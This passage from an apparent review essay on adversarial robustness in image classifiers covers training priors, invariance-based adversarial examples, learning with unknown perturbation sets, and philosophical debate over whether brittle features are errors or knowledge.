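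The balanced version showed little resistance to attacks. Its accuracy under the iterative attack was 39%, up from 11% for the baseline, but the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001. That is about a thirtieth of 8/255, and roughly a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A network that gets most pictures wrong at that limit is unlikely to get many right at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks did better against this kind of attack, but the infant schedule did better against random noise, with about twice their accuracy under the strongest "impulse" noise, and needed less than a quarter of the computation.

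### Is the schedule data or a prior?

The infant schedule uses ordinary photographs and labels, but it is better counted as a prior than as a richer kind of data. An infant's blur comes from its immature eyes and brain, not its surroundings, so the blur is part of the infant's inherited visual system, which is already a prior.

When filtered pictures help a network, the source of the preference depends on whether the benefit comes from the pictures themselves or from their order. People can add filtered pictures to a training set as data, although someone still has to decide that a filtered picture keeps its label. The order of the pictures doesn't change the average loss in standard training, so if it changes what a network learns, that preference comes from the training procedure.

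Lu and colleagues tested this by training a network on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order had a markedly higher shape bias. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller set of controls on a similar method, CATDiet, in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. CATDiet moves from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp in five stages, but does not change contrast in stages. Its networks learn from unlabelled videos of objects, and the training also encourages them to represent neighbouring frames similarly.

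For colour alone, a network's error on corrupted pictures, relative to a reference network, depended on the schedule as follows:

| Colour schedule | Relative error on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8% |
| The same mixture, shuffled | 87.3% |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8% |
| Colour to grey | 94.1% |

Mixing in greyish pictures in shuffled order lowered the error by 3.5 points compared with training on full colour throughout, and putting the pictures in the natural order lowered it by another 2.5. The reverse order raised the error 3.3 points above that of full colour. On these figures, the schedule acts partly as data, through the greyish pictures, and partly as a prior, through their order. Some of the order effect may arise because the natural order ends with pictures like those in the test, while the reverse order ends with nearly grey ones. That cannot explain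 the whole pattern, because full colour throughout did worse than the shuffled mixture.

Cai and colleagues then used their schedule as a warm-up before normal training on video from a camera worn by a young child. Compared with normal training alone, this lowered the error on corrupted frames for all four networks, by 3.6 to 11.4 points. Recognition of silhouettes improved for one network, stayed the same for two and got worse for the fourth. Their ten benchmark datasets include no adversarial attacks, so the study is evidence that staging helps with ordinary corruptions but provides little evidence about brittle features.

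Human preferences also entered through the choice of settings. The curves came from infant measurements, but Lu and colleagues chose how strongly to apply them. They searched over four speeds of development, four starting thresholds and three rates of relaxation, then picked versions by their accuracy and shape bias. The chosen settings also worked on other datasets and network designs without further tuning, so the result is not just an accident of the search.

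### Human judgements and brain recordings

People can also supply judgements about pictures instead of rules about which changes to ignore. In an odd-one-out task, someone looks at three pictures and picks the one that belongs least. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to many such choices and used it to predict the choices for far more triplets. They then fine-tuned existing vision models to match those predictions. The fine-tuned models matched people's judgements of similarity more closely and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

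Training on similarity judgements addresses a different part of the problem from adversarial training. Each judgement compares three clearly different photographs, so it gives no direct information about changes too small to notice. A model could learn that cats are more like dogs than like lorries, but an attacker might still be able to use such a change to make it treat a cat photograph as a lorry.

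Brain recordings can be used in a similar way. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed photographs to mice and recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They then trained a network to classify pictures, penalizing it when its internal measure of how similar two pictures were differed from the similarity measured in the recordings. The network became much better at classifying noisy pictures and somewhat harder to attack. The researchers didn't have to specify an invariance, but the preference the network acquired came from mice, and may match human vision only where the two species see alike.

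### Gradients that look like objects

A network's input gradient shows, for each pixel value, how a small increase would change the score for a class. Plotted as an image, this gradient looks like noise for a standard network but tends to follow the visible object for an adversarially trained one. Changing a photograph step by step along an adversarially trained network's gradient for "cat" gives it features that people recognise as a cat's. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) notes that they resemble the directions that image generators follow when they turn noise into a picture.

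Ganz and colleagues asked whether this works in reverse, so that giving a network such gradients would make it robust. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\;g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $g(x,c)$ is a target direction in which the picture should change to look more like that class. The penalty is zero when every gradient points in its target direction. The network never trains on an attacked picture.

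Despite the name, no person judged these targets. In one version, the target points from the current picture to the average of all training pictures in the class. In the best version, it comes from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise. It is the difference between the direction the model takes when told the class and the direction it takes otherwise. The results for a small network on CIFAR-10 were:

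| Training | Ordinary pictures | Straight-line limit 0.5 | 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty, class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Penalty, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per value | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Adversarial, straight-line 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

The class-average result is surprising because the averages come from the training set, and people add only the rule that a gradient should point towards them. But that rule builds in straight-line distance, because the direction to the average picture and the cosine both depend on ordinary straight-line geometry. Ganz and colleagues suspect that this is why the method works better against attacks measured by straight-line distance. Richardson and Weiss's support vector machine also gained its robustness from straight-line distance.

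The penalty did best where training pictures were scarce. On a dataset with only 5,000, the diffusion version had 43.53% accuracy under attacks that changed each value by up to 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. It was also about 20 points more accurate on ordinary pictures. Adding the penalty to one strong adversarial training method raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78% and ordinary accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59%.

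It is not obvious why the penalty works, because it controls the gradient's direction but not its length. The formula still allows a tiny step in a sensible direction to change the answer. An earlier method, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020), trained gradients to resemble natural pictures, and its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 0.26%. So gradients that look right to people are not enough by themselves, and the particular targets Ganz and colleagues chose seem to matter.

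### Comparing the methods

| Method | What people specify | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A distance measure and a limit | 73.71% at 8/255 |
| Gradient penalty | A rule for the direction towards each class | 23.97% at 8/255 |
| Infant schedule | How blur, contrast and colour change during training | 39% at 0.001 |
| Augmentation alone | A list of transformations | 11% at 0.001 |
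| Similarity judgements | People's choices among pictures | Mainly tested on unfamiliar pictures |
| Brain recordings | Which animals, brain areas and pictures to record | Some improvement over standard training |

The first two rows are both for CIFAR-10, but the leading adversarial network is far larger than the one with the gradient penalty. On the same small network, the comparison is 37.59% to 23.97%. The next two rows come from the same study, with a limit about thirty times smaller.

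Adversarial training clearly performs best when the test uses the perturbation set that people specified in training. The test partly favors it, because no other method here includes that set in its training objective. Under heavy impulse noise, networks trained on the infant schedule were about twice as accurate as the adversarial networks of Lu and colleagues, which had not trained on that noise.

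## What happens when the specified invariance is not the one people meant?

Adversarial training copies the label of each training picture to every picture within a fixed distance of it. This is correct only if people would give all those pictures the same label. If the distance is too small, the network can still change its answer when nothing relevant has changed. If it is too large, the network learns to ignore changes that turn one thing into another.

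In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied what happens when the limit is too large. They call a picture an invariance-based adversarial example if a small change alters its correct label but the model still gives the old one. In the panda example, by contrast, the correct label stayed the same and the model's answer changed.

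### How a 3 becomes a 5

One of their examples starts with a 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Changing 20 of its 784 pixels turns it into a 5. A model that is robust to every change of 20 pixels must still classify it as a 3.

A lower limit would not solve the problem. Sliding the original 3 sideways by one pixel can easily change more than 20 pixels, and the result is still a 3. The 5 then differs from the original in fewer pixels than the shifted 3 does, so any limit on changed pixels that allows the shifted 3 also allows the 5.

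Tramèr and colleagues write $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the label people would give a picture, and $\bot$ for "unrecognisable". For a picture $x$ with label $y$, the smallest change that gives it a different label has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}$$

If a model gives the same answer beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it is wrong about at least one picture near $x$. But a model that is robust only up to $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may still fail on larger changes that people consider harmless, such as the sideways shift. The right limit also varies between pictures, while adversarial training normally uses one limit for all of them.

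Straight-line distance has the same defect on photographs. In one ImageNet example, a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. The distance does not depend on whether the change is concentrated on the bird or spread over the whole picture.

### Testing robust models on altered digits

To test whether this matters in practice, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that alters a digit as little as possible while changing what it shows. The program takes all the dataset's digits with a different label, shifts and rotates them slightly, and picks the one closest to the original. When the limit is on how many pixels can change, the program also groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only those needed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

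Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When the program could change whole pixels, it succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing 26 pixels on average in those cases. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 37. Alterations made by hand within that limit succeeded 88% of the time, so the program's results understate how many digits can change class.

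For the successful alterations, the next table gives the share on which each model agreed with the new human label:

| Model | Whole pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, straight-line distance of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All three models agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. The figures for altered digits are rough, because each column rests on a few dozen pictures. Standard training does badly too, but every robust model in the study did worse. (Scores are higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to alter the model's answer as well.)

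The clearest failure came from a model whose designers had proved that it gives 87% of MNIST's test digits their original labels under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the program's altered digits their original labels 96% of the time, but it agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which people no longer gave to many of these pictures.

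Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models with limits from 0 to 0.4. Each increase in the limit made the models more robust in the usual sense but less likely to match people's labels for the altered digits. A lower limit reduced this problem without removing it. Even models trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the standard model, although changes that small rarely alter what a digit shows. The excess insensitivity also extended further beyond the training limit than the robustness did. A model trained with a limit of 0.3 had very little robustness at 0.4, but one trained at 0.2 was already too insensitive to changes of 0.3 or larger.

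### How a model can be too robust and still accurate

A model can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still get nearly every test digit right. Suppose every pixel in the dataset is exactly black (0) or white (1), and a program rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two before classifying the picture. Rounding leaves the original digits unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on them. It also undoes every change smaller than 0.5, so an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.4 cannot change the program's answers. But a person looks at the picture before rounding, where some strokes have faded and others have appeared in grey, and may see a different digit.

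Tramèr and colleagues explain the general pattern with a small artificial problem. In its simplest form, each input has two numbers. People go by the first, which is 0.5 or −0.5. The second is 1 or −1 and matches the label only 50.5% of the time in the world at large. But people clean up datasets by centring the digits and leaving out odd cases, which can strengthen accidental patterns. Suppose the second number matches the label about 95% of the time in the cleaned data, and an attacker can move each number by up to 0.99. The attacker can change the sign of the first number but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second number therefore has a robust accuracy of about 95% on this dataset but is hardly better than guessing elsewhere.

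The second number is a robust feature but not a human-like one. The number of pixels brighter than one half in an MNIST image may be a real example. It should be of very little use in telling whether a digit is an 8, yet in this dataset it predicts 8s fairly well and survives changes of 0.4. Ilyas and colleagues traced oversensitivity to predictive but brittle features. Here, predictive features that are more robust than the ones people use cause undersensitivity.

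The models agreed with people more often when the training attack also rotated and shifted the digits, presumably because this data augmentation made the accidental patterns less reliable. Models trained with large limits still did worse than the standard model.

These experiments used only MNIST because it was the only image task where researchers could train strongly robust models. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues relied on scattered evidence from other researchers. Changing each pixel value by up to 32/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture from one class towards another, and changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people who label these pictures. Both are well above the usual limit of 8/255, which seemed safe by comparison.

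### A ceiling near 90%

Later work on CIFAR-10 suggests that 8/255 is also too large for some pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training would eventually solve the problem if people kept adding computing power. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic pictures of varying number and quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used:

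$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, but $E'$ remains. Better synthetic pictures lower both $B'$ and $E'$. But even if the synthetic pictures were as good as real ones, the fitted $E'$ would be about 0.5, which corresponds to roughly 90% accuracy on attacked pictures.

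The formula made useful predictions at testable scales. According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computing power on more pictures, beat it by about one point. The 90% ceiling is much less certain. The largest training run used a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, while reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$, so the prediction extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. The record of 73.71%, still unbeaten in April 2026, fits the prediction of slow progress but is too far below the ceiling to test it.

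To see what might cause a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which their best network failed under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, which can interpret pictures, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people also classified the originals, and each did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions.

A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four viewers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the viewers made the same mistake as the network, and many of these pictures clearly show an object of the wrong class. The others show nothing recognisable.

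If people classified the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling from the scaling law, but the match may be partly a coincidence. Nobody tested people on those 7,371 pictures, and the three viewers belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted one particular network. An attack that targeted people might fool them more often, so human accuracy could be lower than 90%.

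Even if the exact number of invalid pictures is wrong, a network that agreed perfectly with people could not get a perfect score, because RobustBench marks a network as wrong when it changes its answer on a picture that now shows something else. Leaving out the 727 invalid pictures raises the best network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

Such pictures probably attracted little notice earlier because an attacker can easily fool a standard network with patterns that people do not see. Those patterns no longer work against a robust network, so the attacker has to make the picture look like the wrong object. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also produce invalid pictures. The network then learns to give such a picture its original label even though that label no longer fits.

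### Changes that nobody listed

A perturbation set can also be too narrow, leaving out changes that people ignore without thinking about them. Adversarial training made networks more accurate on most kinds of corrupted medical images, but it doesn't always help. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) found that it improved robustness to fine and medium-grained disturbances but reduced robustness to broad ones, such as artificial fog, which lightens large areas smoothly. Adversarial training cut accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog can lighten every pixel by far more than 8/255, so a limit on the change to each pixel doesn't cover it, even though people can usually still tell what is in the picture.

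Another way to see which changes a network ignores is to look for very different pictures that it treats as the same. Vision scientists call stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks, which are pictures that produce nearly the same internal response as a natural picture. People often cannot recognise these pictures, so the network is invariant to changes that matter to people.

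Adversarial training seems to reduce this problem inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues note that Engstrom and colleagues found it hard to make a robust network have nearly the same internal response to pictures of different things. Both this finding and the results on digits can be true, because a network's internal response can change noticeably while its final answer stays the same.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) looks for large changes to a picture that leave a model's answer the same. According to the paper, it is an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to these large ones.

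### Learning without knowing the perturbation set

So far, someone has always had to write down the perturbation set before training. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines what a learner can achieve if nobody does. A simple case in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) shows that labelled examples alone are not enough.

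Suppose there are only two inputs, −3 with label 1 and 3 with label 0. A classifier chooses a cut-off and answers 1 for everything at or below it. Any cut-off between the two points fits the data. If an attacker can move the left point by up to 5 and the right point by up to 0.5, the cut-off has to lie between 2 and 2.5. If the attacker can instead move the left point by up to 0.5 and the right point by up to 5, it has to lie between −2.5 and −2. The labelled points are identical in both cases, so the learner cannot work out which cut-off is right by collecting more of them.

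Montasser and colleagues therefore give the learner access to a "perfect attack oracle". The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example. The oracle either returns an allowed change to the example that makes the classifier wrong, or confirms that there is none. If the learner tries a cut-off of 0 and the attacker can move the left point by 5, the oracle might return the point 1 with the label 1. The learner then knows that the cut-off must be at least 1.

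A simple algorithm repeats this for every training example. The learner updates the classifier whenever the oracle returns a failure, and stops after a complete pass without failures. The amount of work depends on the Littlestone dimension of the set of available classifiers, which is the largest number of mistakes that a sequence of examples can force the best possible learner to make if some classifier in the set fits them all. For a million possible cut-offs it is about 20, because a careful learner can rule out half of the remaining cut-offs with each mistake.

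Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with such an oracle can handle every possible perturbation set if and only if this dimension is finite. If the cut-off can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, so there is no such guarantee. Yet with no attacker, learning a cut-off from labelled points is one of the easiest problems in the field. Learning an unknown invariance can therefore be much harder than learning the labels. The learner still needs the oracle even if it already knows the whole data distribution.

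Montasser and colleagues' second algorithm needed fewer training examples but an exponential number of queries to the oracle. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, later reduced that number to a polynomial by training many robust classifiers on random samples of the data and taking a majority vote. The number of queries still grows with the Littlestone dimension.

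### When people know part of the answer

In practice, people usually know something about the perturbation set. Lechner and colleagues assume that the true set belongs to a known family. If the sets in the family are nested, like circles of different sizes around the same point, labelled examples can be enough. The learner finds the largest set for which some available classifier fits all the training data, and uses that classifier. The true set also meets this condition, so it is no larger than the chosen set, and a classifier that withstands the chosen set also withstands the true one.

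This works only if some available classifier is perfectly robust to the true set. Otherwise, the learner needs an attack oracle even when the sets are nested. The learner can also need one when the family mixes several distance measures, because a classifier that is robust by one measure may not be robust by another.

Choosing the largest set that fits the data carries a risk that the theory does not account for. The loss in these theorems penalises a classifier for changing its answer within the true perturbation set, but not for keeping its answer outside that set when the correct label has changed, unless such inputs also appear as ordinary examples. On MNIST, this procedure would favour the sort of overly robust classifier that disagreed with people about the altered digits.

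For some families, even a perfect oracle is not enough. In the example with two points, suppose the attacker's two limits always add up to 6 but the learner does not know the individual limits. Then only one exact cut-off is robust, and any other fails on one of the two points. The oracle can show that a guess is too high or too low, but no fixed number of answers is guaranteed to locate an exact real number.

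Lechner and colleagues show that the learner can avoid this problem by sometimes declining to answer. It trains one classifier to withstand changes to the left point and another to withstand changes to the right point, and answers only when they agree. In the example, it answers at −3 and 3 and abstains on most of the space between. This counts as a success because the loss does not penalise abstaining on altered inputs. Whether abstaining would be acceptable in use depends on how often ordinary inputs fall where the classifier abstains, and on what happens when it gives no answer.

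*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) considers a learner that receives altered inputs one at a time and is given a finite list of possible perturbation sets. The learner runs one predictor for each set, follows the majority, and drops the predictors that make mistakes. When none are left, it starts again with all of them. If the list has $G$ sets and the predictor with the right set makes at most $L$ mistakes, the learner makes at most $(L+1)\log_2 G$. With $L = 10$ and a thousand sets, that is about 110 mistakes. The list can therefore be long, provided the right set is on it. The learner must also be given the original input and its true label after every prediction, which a deployed system often would not be.

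*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) uses a more lenient standard, comparing the learner's result with the best that any available classifier could achieve on a somewhat larger perturbation set. The exact edge of the original set then matters less, which suits cases where people are confident about the kind of change but unsure about its exact size.

### Pictures that people cannot tell apart

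An attack oracle for photographs would need a specification of which changes people consider irrelevant. Montasser and colleagues mention "images indistinguishable to the human eye" as a set people might want, and note that only approximate oracles exist for it. Their guarantee for an imperfect attacker is weaker, because it covers future attacks by the same attacker but a stronger one may still succeed. They conclude that knowledge of the perturbation set "should not be thought of as a free resource".

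A useful classifier cannot follow the rule that two pictures people cannot tell apart must always get the same answer. A 3 can be faded into a 5 in 255 steps, with no pixel changing by more than 1/255 at each step, and people could not see any single step. A classifier that followed the rule would give the same answer at every step and end up calling the 5 a 3. A useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the way. The rule therefore needs exceptions near the boundaries between classes, and nobody can state them without knowing where the boundaries are.

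In a related result, Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure aligned with people is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. A measure is aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same human label than to any picture with a different one. Anyone with such a measure could match the human label every time by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example.

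Some researchers avoid the problem through their definition of an adversarial change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, much as Suggala and colleagues did with their reference classifier. This definition is closer to what people mean than a pixel limit is. But applying it requires knowing the true label of every altered picture, which the classifier is supposed to provide.

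*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids this problem by using a task whose labels a program can compute. The task is to decide whether the curve in a picture crosses itself. A network trained on 66 million such pictures classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. Adversarial pixel changes that were very hard to see cut its accuracy to 12.86%.

They then let the attack change only the numbers that generate the curve, and recomputed the true label after each change. The most effective attack left accuracy at 94.8%, and the pictures it made the model misclassify tended to be hard for people to classify too. Larger changes to the curve altered the true label more often. Anyone who measured robustness without recomputing the labels would have counted many correct answers as errors. No program can compute the true label for pictures of cats, and the one for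 curves works only on pictures that the generator can draw.

People can also specify harmless changes with examples instead of a formula. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative model on pairs of original and altered pictures, and uses the changes the model can produce as the perturbation set. Classifiers trained against these sets were more robust to corruptions, including some from outside the training distribution. Someone still has to choose the pairs and decide that both pictures in each pair should have the same label.

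### Is human perception a fixed standard?

All of these approaches treat human judgement as the correct answer, but human judgement varies with conditions. Bartoldson and colleagues discuss several experiments in which attacks designed for networks also misled people. In Elsayed and colleagues (2018), attacks on networks without robust training misled people only when they had limited time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that changes with a small straight-line length, which researchers often describe as mostly unnoticeable, can mislead people about detailed ImageNet photographs. The effect was stronger when the attack targeted a robust network, and some people might not find the right category even with extra time. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that subtle changes designed to fool networks can influence people's choices.

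If people still see the wrong object in a perturbed picture after a long look, the picture has arguably changed class, and a network that changes its answer matches their judgement. The problem is then that the perturbation set includes that picture. If people make the mistake only at a glance, the original label is still right by their own later judgement. But what people see then depends on how long they look, so someone has to decide which judgement the specification should use.

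The human studies in this section required decisions of that kind. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label only if at least 70% of viewers agreed on it. Bartoldson and colleagues used four viewers, one of which was GPT-4, and kept the old label if two of them chose it or if one person was confident in it. A stricter rule for keeping the old label would have made more pictures invalid and raised the network's adjusted score. Even the best available measurements of human judgement therefore depend partly on thresholds that researchers chose.

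## Are features that people cannot perceive errors or knowledge?

Even an exact description of how people see would not show that a model should use the same features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a preference for human-like features has to come from people, but they do not argue that those features are better. Human-like features may sometimes be worse, since people build telescopes and thermometers to get beyond what they can perceive. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) asked whether science should rely on features that predict well but that people find inscrutable.

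### Green and grue

Buckner starts from a puzzle that Nelson Goodman called the "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far is green, and we take this as evidence that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but that claim predicts that emeralds will be blue after $t$. Goodman called properties that support predictions about new cases "projectible", and the riddle is to explain why green is projectible and grue is not.

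Grue seems artificial to us because we define it using green, blue and a date. To a community that grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before $t$, green after), green would seem artificial, because its members would have to define it as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we favour green only because our ways of classifying things have long relied on it, which might be a historical accident.

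W. V. Quine gave a more reassuring answer in 1969. He argued that green strikes us as natural because evolution shaped our sense of similarity, and recognising green things helped our ancestors while recognising grue ones did not. This gives us some reason to trust the features we notice.

Quine's answer leaves open whether predictive but inscrutable features are good guides. Our ancestors' survival is evidence that the features people notice are good guides, but not that the features people miss are bad ones, especially in fields like particle physics, where our ancestors had nothing to predict. Quine expected mature sciences to abandon intuitive similarity piece by piece and keep whatever made for successful theories. Buckner suggests that neural networks could give science a different starting point.

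The riddle also shows why an ordinary test set is weak evidence that a feature is projectible. Test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so they are like more emeralds dug up before $t$. Blurred and noisy pictures come closer to testing what happens after $t$. The standard classifier for tissue slides lost most of its accuracy on those pictures, which suggests that many of its features were not projectible to them. The adversarially trained classifier also lost accuracy, so a feature that survives small pixel changes isn't necessarily projectible. Andrews (2025) similarly argues that machine learning is a form of induction and needs concepts or theory before it can begin.

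### Between signal and noise

Researchers had mostly treated the features behind adversarial examples either as noise or as real patterns in the data. Buckner adds a third possibility, the artefact, which is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about the position and brightness of the light source, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on that source.

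Human perception produces artefacts too. On one of Buckner's cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine, which Buckner had nowhere else in the country. The migraine perfectly predicted that Buckner was in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

The example closest to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at $x=0$, the sum of the first $n$ waves is

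$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

Just after the jump, this sum overshoots. With 5 waves it peaks at 1.182, at $x = 0.314$. With 125 waves it peaks at 1.179, at $x = 0.013$. Adding waves moves the peak closer to the jump but hardly lowers it. The overshoot therefore shows very well where the jump is but is unreliable for the signal's height. Whether an artefact like this counts as an error depends on what people want to know. Someone timing heartbeats might welcome it, while someone reading off a voltage to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

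A feature can be real even if people cannot perceive it. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, and plumage that looks drab to us may contain contrasts that matter in courtship. Buckner's scientific example is AlphaFold, a network that beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first protein-folding contest. Later work suggested that such networks may depend on complex "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints resemble the brittle features of image classifiers, and leaves open whether the fingerprints are artefacts.

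### Sorting features by cause

Buckner proposes three ways to tell whether these features are errors or knowledge. The first is a taxonomy that groups features by what produces them. Goh had already described two kinds of useful but brittle feature. The first kind, an ensemble, adds up many weak features into a strong one, and Buckner thinks scientists in a mature field might keep it. Scientists can discard the second kind, a contaminated feature, because its robust part alone predicts at least as well, but the permuted-label result showed that contamination is not the main explanation for image classifiers.

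Superposition comes closest to the kind of theory Buckner wanted. Like the Gibbs overshoot, the interference it causes is a predictable error from representing something with too few components. Stevinson and colleagues find that weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, can compress a network's internal representation into so few dimensions that interference occurs, even if the network has no built-in bottleneck.

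The way a network packs features internally explains its vulnerability better than it explains why brittle features are predictive. Some brittle features carry information about unaltered photographs, and the packing cannot have put that information in the photographs. It may come from the camera, the compression software, or the choices of the people who assembled the dataset.

### Triangulation

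Sociologists often have no fully trustworthy method, so they study the same question with several methods and trust an answer that recurs across them. Buckner suggests doing the same with machine learning methods. Li and colleagues in effect ran this test when they compared label training with three label-free methods. Brittle features did badly on CIFAR-10, and the gap between brittle and robust features was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, where the worst ratio was 0.134 for brittle features and 0.672 for robust ones.

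Li and colleagues also extracted brittle features from the label-free networks, which partly addresses the concern that their test favoured label training. Those features did not carry over to other methods either, so each learning method seems to pick up its own brittle features.

But triangulation can make an artefact look real or a real feature look like an artefact. Every camera with a lens can produce flare, so agreement among cameras doesn't show that the flare was in the scene. Networks trained on similar data also develop similar interference, according to Stevinson and colleagues, so several networks can share an artefact. Observers can also disagree about a feature that is real. People with ordinary colour vision would agree that the drab plumage has no pattern, but the bird would be right that it has one. The results of Li and colleagues therefore don't show that brittle features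 are unreal.

### Intervention

Buckner's remaining test is whether acting on a feature changes anything else. Treating the migraine would not alter the forest, but if biologists could act on an interaction fingerprint and produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is real. Buckner worried that this test was too strict for some sciences. The version Buckner published later in 2020 drops it and proposes weighing a feature's intelligibility against other virtues of an explanation, such as precision and fit with background theory.

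Adversarial attacks differ from the intervention test because they change the picture and measure the classifier's response. They show that the classifier uses a pattern, but not that the pattern belongs to cats. Painting over the ears in a photograph doesn't change the cat either. A better test would vary the animal and the equipment separately, for example by photographing the same cats with different lenses, sensors and compression settings. A pattern that varied with the equipment would be an artefact, and one that varied with the cats would not.

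None of the experiments on brittle features described so far did this. The closest evidence is the drop in accuracy on blurred and compressed medical images, but it is ambiguous because blur would also remove real fine texture, such as the grain of fur. Nobody yet knows how many useful brittle features are facts about the objects rather than about the photographs.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

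Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Researchers use the name for models relying on a cue that fails elsewhere. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the opposite case, where a network predicts well from features that generalise but that no human has a concept for. Boge thinks Buckner presented this more as an opportunity than as a problem. If such cases occur, scientists will have successful predictions but no theory of why they succeed.

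Boge also doubts that such a network has "alien concepts". If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive who had put on a little make-up, we would suspect that something was wrong with the officer before concluding that the officer had an alien concept of faces. Boge prefers the term "functional concept proxies", meaning internal patterns that function as concepts on some tasks and fail on others.

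Buckner (2021) argued that the labels networks give to adversarial examples may be correct. One reason is that a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot indicate that a picture only looks like the thing the label names. In one series of experiments, people guessed the labels that networks gave to adversarial images at rates well above chance. Boge replies that these images are a selected subset. This seems right about the panda image that a network labels "gibbon", since nobody could guess that label from a change they cannot see.

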